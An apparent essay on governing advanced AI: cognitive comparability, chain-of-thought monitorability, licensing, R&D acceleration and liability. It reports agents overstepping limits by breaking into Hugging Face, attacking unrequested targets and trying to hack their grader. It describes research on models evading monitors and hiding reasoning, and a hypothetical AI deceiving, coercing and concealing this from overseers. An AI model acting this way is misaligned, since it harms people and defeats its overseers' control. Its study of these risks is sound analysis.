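Tony Rost thinks that the whole theory of governance depends on people being able to understand those who govern them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses the term cognitive comparability for "a rough parity of cognitive architecture between governors and governed". The main argument goes roughly like this:

1. Power over people is acceptable only if they, or others acting for them, can assess the reasons behind decisions, evaluate the results, and contest decisions they object to.
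2. They can do these things only if their minds work in roughly the same way as the minds of those in power.
3. An AI system far more capable than any human institution would not be comparable in this way.
4. People would therefore lose all these abilities together, because each depends on being able to evaluate the system independently.

Rost discusses a hypothetical AI with official authority, such as one that verifies compliance with a treaty. The instruments in the AI Act instead give people authority over the AI. But those people also have to evaluate the system independently, and Rost says some of the analysis already applies to regulators of language models.

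The second premise looks too strong, because people can judge some authorities by their results. Most patients couldn't follow a surgeon's reasoning, but they can find out how many of the surgeon's patients survived. The philosopher Joseph Raz defended a view of authority that allows for this, and Rost considers it the most promising route. Rost replies that a far more capable system might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It might also predict which figures people would use to judge it, and influence those figures. This reply is persuasive for a system that manages an economy, because there is only one economy to observe, but weaker for a system that reads X-rays, because a hospital can compare thousands of its readings with what doctors later found.

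The third premise depends on a distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. A system is opaque if people lack the tools to see how it reasons, though better research may provide them. It is incomprehensible if people could not follow its reasoning even with full access. Rost expects superintelligence to normally be incomprehensible, because a system that reasoned only in ways humans can follow would lose its advantage. Rost also accepts that the conclusion about legitimacy would change substantially if the problem were only opacity.

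People already govern organisations that no individual understands, which seems to count against the argument. Regulators ground unsafe aircraft even though no single engineer knows how to build every part of an airliner, and parliaments change central banks' mandates even though few legislators could run the banks' economic models. Rost answers that the capability gap in such cases is bounded. Legislators can replace a central bank's leaders, and they have staff economists who can tell whether the bank is meeting its inflation target.

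An aircraft manufacturer divides its work among people, and for each part a regulator can find an outsider with similar skills. The employees also have their own careers and consciences, so some may report a cover-up. Both safeguards would be weaker at a company that relied on thousands of copies of one AI model, because there might be no outsider as skilled as the model and the copies would tend to share its faults.

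The objection does expose a weakness in Rost's argument. Rost calls a capability gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to sustain the usual mechanisms of governance. Those mechanisms therefore fail under a radical gap by definition, and the argument gives no way to judge how large such a gap would be or whether AI is close to it. The claim that the checks would fail together is more informative. If it is right, a government cannot make up for overseers who don't understand a system by adding hearings, reports and rights of appeal, because these depend on the same understanding.

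### Reading a model's reasoning

Current models write down much of their reasoning, which gives developers an unusually direct way to follow it. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this chain of thought and raise an alarm if it describes a plan to cheat or cause harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) called this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity. In December 2025, OpenAI found that in almost every setting it studied, monitoring the chain of thought was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone.

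A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. Most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and anyone who reads the paper can follow the calculation. Similarly, a model that has to write out a complicated plan to carry it out leaves evidence of the plan. Reed and colleagues object that a model's account of its reasoning has no necessary connection with the truth. This objection applies more to explanations a model gives afterwards than to reasoning it had to write out to solve the problem.

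A monitor gets less from the chain of thought if the model becomes able to do harder work without writing, or becomes better at controlling what it writes. Researchers have studied both possibilities in 2026. *Loss of Oversight*, a May report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for Britain's AISI, identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, based on a literature review and 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities. For example, future models might store their memories as lists of numbers instead of text, or reason entirely in their internal state.

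The interviewees disagreed about whether models of the latter kind will replace today's and whether watching a system's actions would be enough to prevent harm. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, but that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties it depends on. Taylor, in a personal comment, calls present oversight "pretty decent".

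The interview study rates how likely and how severe each problem is. These ratings are judgements, and they cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research. The researchers state that they do not apply to substantially superhuman systems. The ratings therefore suggest that people could lose much of their ability to follow AI reasoning while AI is still at stage two.

Measurements from later in the year mostly support the warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, studied how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models did better without written reasoning if their base model, the version that comes out of pre-training, had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as uncertain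 as if choosing among eight equally likely words. Companies try to lower perplexity because this generally makes models more capable, so they may be making models harder to monitor without intending to.

Some changes to a model's design had the same effect. The pseudonymous writer draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers of the network several times before it produces each word. This lets the model do more computation that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. Unlike better prediction, a particular design is something a company could reject or a regulator could restrict.

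On 2 December, AISI published its follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models before release and found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Without writing out its working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The best model tested earlier had managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

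Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In simulations with weak security, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to evade a monitor that saw only their actions. The monitor still caught nearly all attempts that required the most complex actions.

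These tests have limits. A 40-minute mathematics problem is much smaller than a project that would take a person weeks, and a model would probably still have to write a lot to plan such a project. The models in the tests of written reasoning were following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures on how often they control their reasoning in ordinary use. In March 2026 OpenAI had judged this kind of control unlikely to be a major risk at the time. According to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), it is still an open question whether models that control their reasoning better are harder to monitor.

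Developers can also counteract the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that substantially restored the monitorability of models that other training had made harder to read. The method also helped monitors predict the behaviour of ordinary models on three benchmarks. OpenAI's December 2025 study found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match a larger one reasoning briefly and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power. To some extent, then, a company can pay for readable reasoning, and a regulator could require it to.

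No such requirement exists, but developers have some duty to report. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, explains that the 2025 position paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the EU's code of practice they do this through a filing to the AI Office. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the position paper and has warned against a race into unmonitorability. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that companies must not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise. They were writing after a summer in which OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting platform. After an incident like that, the agents' written reasoning may be the best evidence of what they were trying to do.

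### A proof that nobody has read in full

Sometimes people can rely on a result without following the reasoning. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude had helped to find. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Reading it at ten seconds a line, for eight hours every working day, would take almost 24 years. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day.

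They could do this because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results by a fixed set of rules. An invalid step anywhere in the 17 million lines would make the check fail, whether it was a mistake or an attempt to deceive, so nobody has to trust Claude or know how it found the argument.

People still have to confirm that the kernel works properly, that the proof uses only accepted axioms, and that the theorem is the one they care about. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, states that every point where the zeta function equals zero is either a negative even number or a complex number with real part ½. Stating this in Lean takes only a few lines, but people also have to check the definitions those lines rely on.

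A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with independent computer checks. One person could read it in about five weeks. It is more useful than the long proof to anyone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true, but it adds little certainty that the hypothesis is true.

The long proof also complicates Rost's distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. Every step is open to inspection and simple enough for a trained person to check, yet nobody could follow the whole proof. An AI system can evidently surpass human experts by producing a huge number of ordinary steps, without reasoning in ways that humans can't. When this is how it surpasses them, people can still check its work by using a machine to verify the steps.

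### Which regulatory questions have exact answers

An overseer can use this method only if she can state exactly what she wants to know. Some questions in AI regulation come close:

| Question | Exact version | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model on sale the one that the auditors tested? | Both files have the same digital fingerprint | Whether the company actually runs that file |
| Did training exceed 10^25 operations? | The logged operations add up to more than 10^25 | Whether the log is complete |
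| Can an agent make payments without approval? | The payment program rejects every request that lacks a valid signature | Whether the person who signed understood the request |
| Does a medical system ever exceed the maximum dose? | No output is above the limit for the patient's recorded weight | Whether the limit and the recorded weight are right |
| Is the model safe? | None that people agree on | Nearly everything |

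Programmers have proved facts of this kind about real software. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, behaves exactly as its specification requires. They had to assume that the hardware and the compiler, which turns the code into machine instructions, worked correctly. Regulators who relied on such a proof would also need ordinary inspectors to check that the company had installed the program.

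"Safe" is much harder to define. Suppose a legislature called a model safe if its outputs never cause serious harm. A paragraph about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed could help one reader avoid an accident and help another poison someone, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether it is harmful. A proof that the model is safe would need a formal description of the readers, their intentions, what they already know and how the physical world works. The proof would apply only to the world as described, so someone would have to judge whether the description was accurate. For a very capable system, this could be as hard as judging the system itself.

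Lawmakers could instead replace "safe" with a list of exact properties, such as never releasing a patient's records or never exceeding a specified dose. Proving that a system has these properties would be valuable, but the system could still cause harm in ways the list omitted, and a more capable system has more ways to do so. Rost describes a similar regress, in which judging whether a measure captures what people care about may require the abilities they lack.

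For questions that have an exact form, greater AI capability makes oversight easier. Proofs about software used to take experts years, and AI can now produce proofs far too long for any person to write. Regulators could therefore require proofs about the ordinary programs that control a model's access to money, files and machines. Such a program can reliably block an unapproved payment even if nobody understands the model that requested it. The proof does not cover the model's messages to the person who approves payments. If a convincing but false message leads her to approve a payment, the program will let it through.

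## Licensing and the time to decide

A person who approves an agent's payments may have only seconds to decide, whereas a licensing authority can take months. The firm has to wait for the authority's decision before going ahead.

Licensing works in much the same way for medicines, aircraft and power stations. A firm applies for permission to take a risky step and submits evidence that the step is safe. Officials examine the evidence and refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as reporting accidents. If the product later proves dangerous, they can revoke the licence. The burden of proof lies with the applicant, so officials who can't tell whether a product is safe can refuse it, whereas an auditor with the same doubts can usually only report them.

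In late 2026 nobody needs a licence to train or release a frontier model in the EU or the United States. The charter in the Sanders and Casar bill would be one, with training compute deciding who has to apply. A licence of this kind protects the public if four premises hold:

1. The risky step comes after the decision.
2. The regulator can judge the evidence.
3. The product stays as it was when the regulator approved it.
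4. The decision arrives while it still matters.

Medicines meet these conditions fairly well. A new drug can't harm the public while it is still in the laboratory, its molecules don't change after approval, and a competitor's discovery doesn't invalidate its trial results.

The second premise rests largely on tests, which have all the weaknesses that auditors face. But a regulator can sometimes reject a poor application without any special insight into the model. In May, METR (2026) explained why Anthropic's February case on automated research fell short. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

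### Models at work before release

A licence for public release protects people only if an unreleased model is harmless, and AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's August risk report described extensive internal use of its most capable models for research and engineering, and Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that the company merged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that daily code output per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

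Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and that by April 2026 Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times the original speed. Mythos Preview was unreleased at the time, so a regulator who licensed only releases would have had no say in whether the model could help build its successors.

Models can also do harm from inside a company, as OpenAI's internal agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computers. That is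 a forecast, but the incident alone refutes the assumption that risk starts with release.

Lawmakers could move the decision to the start of internal deployment, but that start has no obvious date. Engineers can try half-trained versions of a model during the training run, and a company may let a model suggest experiments long before it lets the model run them. A statute would need to specify a definite event, such as the first time a model writes code for the company's training systems. Lawmakers could also require permission before training begins, but officials would then have no model to test and would have to judge the plan, the company's security and the results from the previous model.

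### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The case for an earlier decision depends partly on how much internal use speeds up research. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether capabilities were growing faster and how much of any change was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

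For the first question, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated overall that the rate had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

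This result depends partly on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed. Regulators who see only released models may therefore notice an acceleration late.

On the second question, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. But according to the report quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

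METR attached serious caveats. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

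Two critics doubt that AI labour explains so much of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and K is the compute for experiments. In this model, doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Once Tadepalli counts the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

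The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that the acceleration may be a single step. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have adopted the same technique later. METR also thinks that factors other than AI influenced the late-2025 acceleration, but attributes most of the current pace to AI.

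Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, draws a much more alarming conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Because labour is only one input to research, Cotra estimates that AI must speed up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold to double overall progress. Staff informally report a gain close to that, at twelvefold. If this effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

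The evidence that the pace has increased is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why. A licensing authority has to cope with the faster pace whatever its cause, but restricting internal use would substantially slow progress only if AI labour is an important part of the cause. If Tadepalli is right, limiting research compute might work better.

### How far the frontier moves during a review

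If frontier capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during a review of t months. With a doubling every four months and a three-month review, the factor is 2^0.75, or about 1.7.

METR's 50% time horizon is one measure of capability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR calculates it from over a hundred software tasks. Suppose the best model available has a horizon of 10 hours when its developer applies for a licence. When the decision arrives three months later, the best model available has a horizon of about 17 hours. Doubling the horizon does not double the danger, which may depend on one particular skill.

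METR's estimate for Anthropic describes the growth of an index, which has no natural doubling time. But if the same speed-up applied to a quantity that used to double every eight months, that quantity would now double about every 4.2 months. The pace is uncertain, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The table therefore covers a range.

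| Length of review | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 60 days | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 90 days | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

A licensing decision can still be right after the frontier has moved, because the model under review has not changed. If it was too dangerous on the day of the application, it probably still is. But refusing a model does less good once rivals outside the licensing system have built its equal. If a company finishes a new model every two months and each review takes six, three models are waiting at any time, and officials are always studying products that the company has already replaced. The company also loses more by waiting when the frontier moves quickly, so it presses harder for a quick decision.

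Real reviews are already short. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, tested it on five tasks, and called the evaluation preliminary. At a doubling every four months, the frontier moves by less than a tenth in that time, but two weeks is very little time to look for a rare or hidden danger.

More money would pay for a larger staff that could review several models at once, but it can't shorten every test. If agents start to work on their own for weeks, examiners will have to run them for four weeks to see how they behave in the fourth, or build a convincing simulation of the first three. The minimum time needed for a good review may therefore grow as models improve, while the frontier advances faster.

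### Licensing changes in advance

Developers usually change a model soon after it is approved. They may retrain it, give it new tools or let it run for longer, and any of these changes can add abilities that the regulator never saw. A licensing system therefore has to define which changes need a new application, because reviewing every change would create a constant backlog, while reviewing none would soon leave the licence covering a model that nobody had examined.

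The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a milder version of this problem in medical software. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the tests each must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

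Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays. The plan might allow its maker to retrain it on scans from new hospitals, as long as it still detects at least 95% of the cases in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. Retraining it to detect tumours would need a new application. The FDA can in effect license a range of future products this way because the purpose and the limits are easy to state.

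Rost rates accountability under the FDA's system as strong. The agency makes manufacturers report problems, holds public committee meetings, and can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, 76% of them in radiology. Most were narrow systems whose performance FDA reviewers could still assess, and none used generative AI. Rost takes this as a sign that the next jump in capability may test the system's limits.

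A change plan could work for some updates to a frontier model. A regulator might let a developer make the model faster, add languages or adjust its tone, as long as its scores on agreed tests of hacking and biology stayed below a set level. The plan would be much less useful for a new generation of the model, because nobody can list in advance everything a more capable general-purpose system will be able to do. A model with a dangerous ability that no test covers would pass. The approach probably suits stage one AI, where examiners know which abilities to look for, and parts of stage two.

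### Company frameworks as private licences

Without a public licence, the leading AI companies have been licensing themselves. Rost describes their voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems. A company's safety framework names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company should have before it develops or uses a model with those capabilities. The company's researchers write the equivalent of a licence application, and its executives decide whether to approve it.

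Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, the July 2026 version requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the speed-up plausibly come from AI rather than from compute or other inputs.

The events of 2026 show how hard such a trigger is to apply. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version expressed more doubt, with a central estimate just below two and an acknowledgement that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks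 from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's prospectus then stated that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

One problem is that the threshold of 2 falls within METR's margin of error, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so honest evaluators with the same data can disagree about whether Anthropic has passed it. Lawmakers could make the duty apply as soon as the upper end of the interval reached the threshold. That would be cautious, but it would also stop companies from benefiting from imprecise measurements.

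The larger weakness is what happens after a breach. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. The company withdrew that unilateral commitment in February 2026. By June, according to Tom's Hardware, its position was that it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change who leads.

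The reasoning is understandable, but it leaves the private licence with no binding power to refuse permission. Anthropic can still choose to hold back. It postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and the model's alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. But a company can drop such restraint as freely as it adopts it. The private licence fails because of competition, and it would fail even if everyone understood the models perfectly.

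### Amodei's proposals

Amodei agrees that companies can't fix this alone, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. In a policy essay from June, Amodei described transparency laws and export controls as measures that were "not enough". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which appeared on 30 November, goes further and outlines a federal law with five parts. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

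- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or to use one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
- **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test every frontier model for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.
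- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with roughly the access that employees have to its safety practices and risk controls.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A model with significantly greater capabilities could not help to build future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing.** Legislation would moderate the rate at which capability advances across the industry.

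Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. To keep China from catching up during a slowdown, he wants strong controls on chips, on remote access to data centres and on distillation. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators and already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on its successors.

The power to block training and internal use largely fixes the first premise, since the decision would come before the company could use a model. The waiting period helps with the fourth. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 78 days, so 90 days would leave time for one assessment of that depth, but 14 days would not.

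A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much the wait would slow progress. Suppose progress depends entirely on the best AI model researchers may use, and capability would double every four months without a wait. With a wait of w months, capability C grows at the rate a × C(t − w), where a is the growth rate without a wait. Growth is still exponential, but its rate r is lower and satisfies r = a × e^(−rw). A 14-day wait lengthens the doubling time from 4 months to about 4.3, a 60-day wait to 5.2, and a 90-day wait to 5.7. Frontier capability would grow by a factor of 1.4 during a 90-day review, compared with 1.7 over the same period without a wait.

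The real effect would probably be smaller, because some progress comes from people and from more compute. The wait therefore gives officials more time without stopping the process it is meant to control. If each new model speeds up research more than the last, more progress will happen during each 90-day wait, and a legislature would have to keep lengthening the wait or use the separate power to set the pace.

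The proposals still depend on the second premise. Embedded evaluators would see much more evidence than outsiders do, but access alone wouldn't ensure that they understood it. Someone must also decide when a model is "significantly" more capable, and a company could split one large advance into several small ones, none of which would trigger an assessment. Lorica raises the related problem of defining AI-driven self-improvement, which a statutory ban would also face. The third premise holds only in part, because new models would need an assessment while new tools for an old model might not.

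### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Anthropic is an obvious suspect because it leads the field, and Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Fixed costs also favour large firms. If a licence required $50 million of testing and paperwork, that would be about 0.5% of Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute, but it could put a start-up out of business.

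Some doubts about motive predate the November essay. Anthropic discussed a pause in June, days after confidentially filing to go public, and Scientific American reported that sceptics saw such statements as business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. METR's later findings weaken that charge, at least against Anthropic, because they suggest that the company's public report in August understated the acceleration.

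A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and the blocking power would bind Anthropic too. Lawmakers could limit the advantage to large firms by exempting small developers and funding the tests with a levy on revenue. Self-interest is a better reason to check the proposal's details than to reject it, and the most important detail is whether the evaluators are independent.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises this part of the September plan. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and Karpf argues that an evaluator earning a fifth as much as the colleagues at the next desk will eventually apply for one. Karpf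 compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

The November version partly answers this, because it would make evaluators compulsory and give the government the final decision, but it leaves open who would choose and pay the evaluators. METR's report shows why this matters. Anthropic showed METR a great deal and let it disclose that the report had redactions, but decided what everyone else could read. Officials deciding on a licence would need a legal right to the full evidence, regardless of what is made public.

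Congress may never consider these details. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Karpf would rather not wait for a system the industry has helped to design. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

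## Liability and insurance

Under liability, a firm can release a product without permission but has to pay for the harm it causes, and expecting to pay gives the firm a reason to be careful beforehand. Suppose a company sells software that sets the doses on hospital pumps, and there is a 5% chance that the software will cause $1 million of injury. Another round of testing would cost $20,000 and lower the chance to 2%. The testing prevents $30,000 of expected harm, so a company that expects to pay for injuries will do it even if no official requires it.

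Courts mainly use two rules to decide when a company must pay for harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than it reasonably should have, for example by skipping tests. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took reasonable care. Courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and he would treat the development of frontier AI in much the same way.

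Strict liability is simpler for a court, which doesn't have to decide how much testing was reasonable. It also leaves the company with the remaining $20,000 of expected harm, so the company gains from any further precaution it can invent. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that this matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, and a firm liable only for negligence could stop at well-established practices. Other lawyers doubt that one rule can suit every case. Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) proposes different rules for different kinds of AI harm.

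Under either rule, somebody has to trace the harm to the firm, and the firm has to be able to pay. Some victims also have to survive to sue, and courts have to be still working to hear their cases. Under negligence, a court also has to judge how much care the firm owed, and audits may be the main evidence.

### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows why such a firm takes too little care. A firm with $30,000 loses the same amount whether the court awards $30,000 or $100,000, so the last $70,000 of liability gives it no reason to take more care.

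If an AI company has $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion). But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is at most $0.5 billion (1% of $50 billion). If damages are its only reason to be careful, it will spend no more than $0.5 billion on prevention, even though spending up to $10 billion to remove the risk would benefit society.

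The liability rule affects how much of that $0.5 billion the company will spend. The table compares three safety measures, each of which would halve the risk and so prevent $5 billion of expected harm. The negligence column covers the case where courts consider the measure part of reasonable care, so a company that adopts it owes nothing.

| Cost of the measure | Company's saving under strict liability | Company's saving under negligence | Does the company adopt it? |
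|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes, under both rules |
| $0.4 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion | Only under negligence |
| $2 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion | No |

Negligence does better in the middle row because adopting the measure removes the company's whole liability, while under strict liability it removes only half. Shavell found this advantage in general, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability leads to more care when care requires spending money rather than effort, because a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money anyway. At a 1% risk, this reduces the effective cost of safety by at most 1%, too little to change any row of the table. Neither rule gets the company to adopt the $2 billion measure, which is worth two and a half times its cost.

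If investors valued the same company at $1.5 trillion, it could sell new shares to pay a judgment of $70 billion, but probably not one of $1 trillion. Most of the $1.5 trillion is an estimate of future profits, which depend on customers, staff and permission to operate. A company whose model had just done $1 trillion of damage would probably lose all three, and its shares would be almost worthless long before a court reached a verdict.

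Shareholders would still want to avoid losing $1.5 trillion. At a 1% risk, their expected loss is $15 billion, more than the expected harm, so they have a real incentive to be careful. Liability adds very little to that incentive, because the shares would collapse whether or not anyone sued. Competitive pressure can also outweigh it. If six months of extra safety work would let a rival take the lead and cost shareholders a tenth of the company's value, or $150 billion, they do better on average by accepting the risk. They also can't lose more than the company is worth, however large the disaster.

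Shavell reviewed several remedies, but most of them would be inadequate for a harm of this size. Lawmakers could require companies to hold minimum assets, but no AI company has $1 trillion to set aside. They could extend liability to a parent company or an investor with some control over the developer. If a parent or investor with $100 billion shared the liability, the two firms' combined expected payment would rise to $1.5 billion, still far below $10 billion. Criminal penalties can deter an executive whose company has no assets left, but prosecutors usually have to prove intent or recklessness. Direct safety regulation doesn't depend on the firm's wealth, but Shavell notes that its value depends on the regulator's ability to write suitable rules.

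None of this requires an especially capable AI, since the owner of a chemical plant can be judgment-proof too. Capability matters because it raises the maximum harm a single product can do.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Because courts can't collect damages after such a catastrophe, Weil proposes that they collect earlier, from firms whose systems cause a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse. These firms would pay compensation plus punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the disaster that didn't happen.

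Weil illustrates this with an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them. It hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI that monitors it. The drug then injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The calculation is:

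- Compensation: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million.
- Expected cost of the catastrophe: 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion.
- Punitive damages for each participant: $2 billion / 100 = $20 million.

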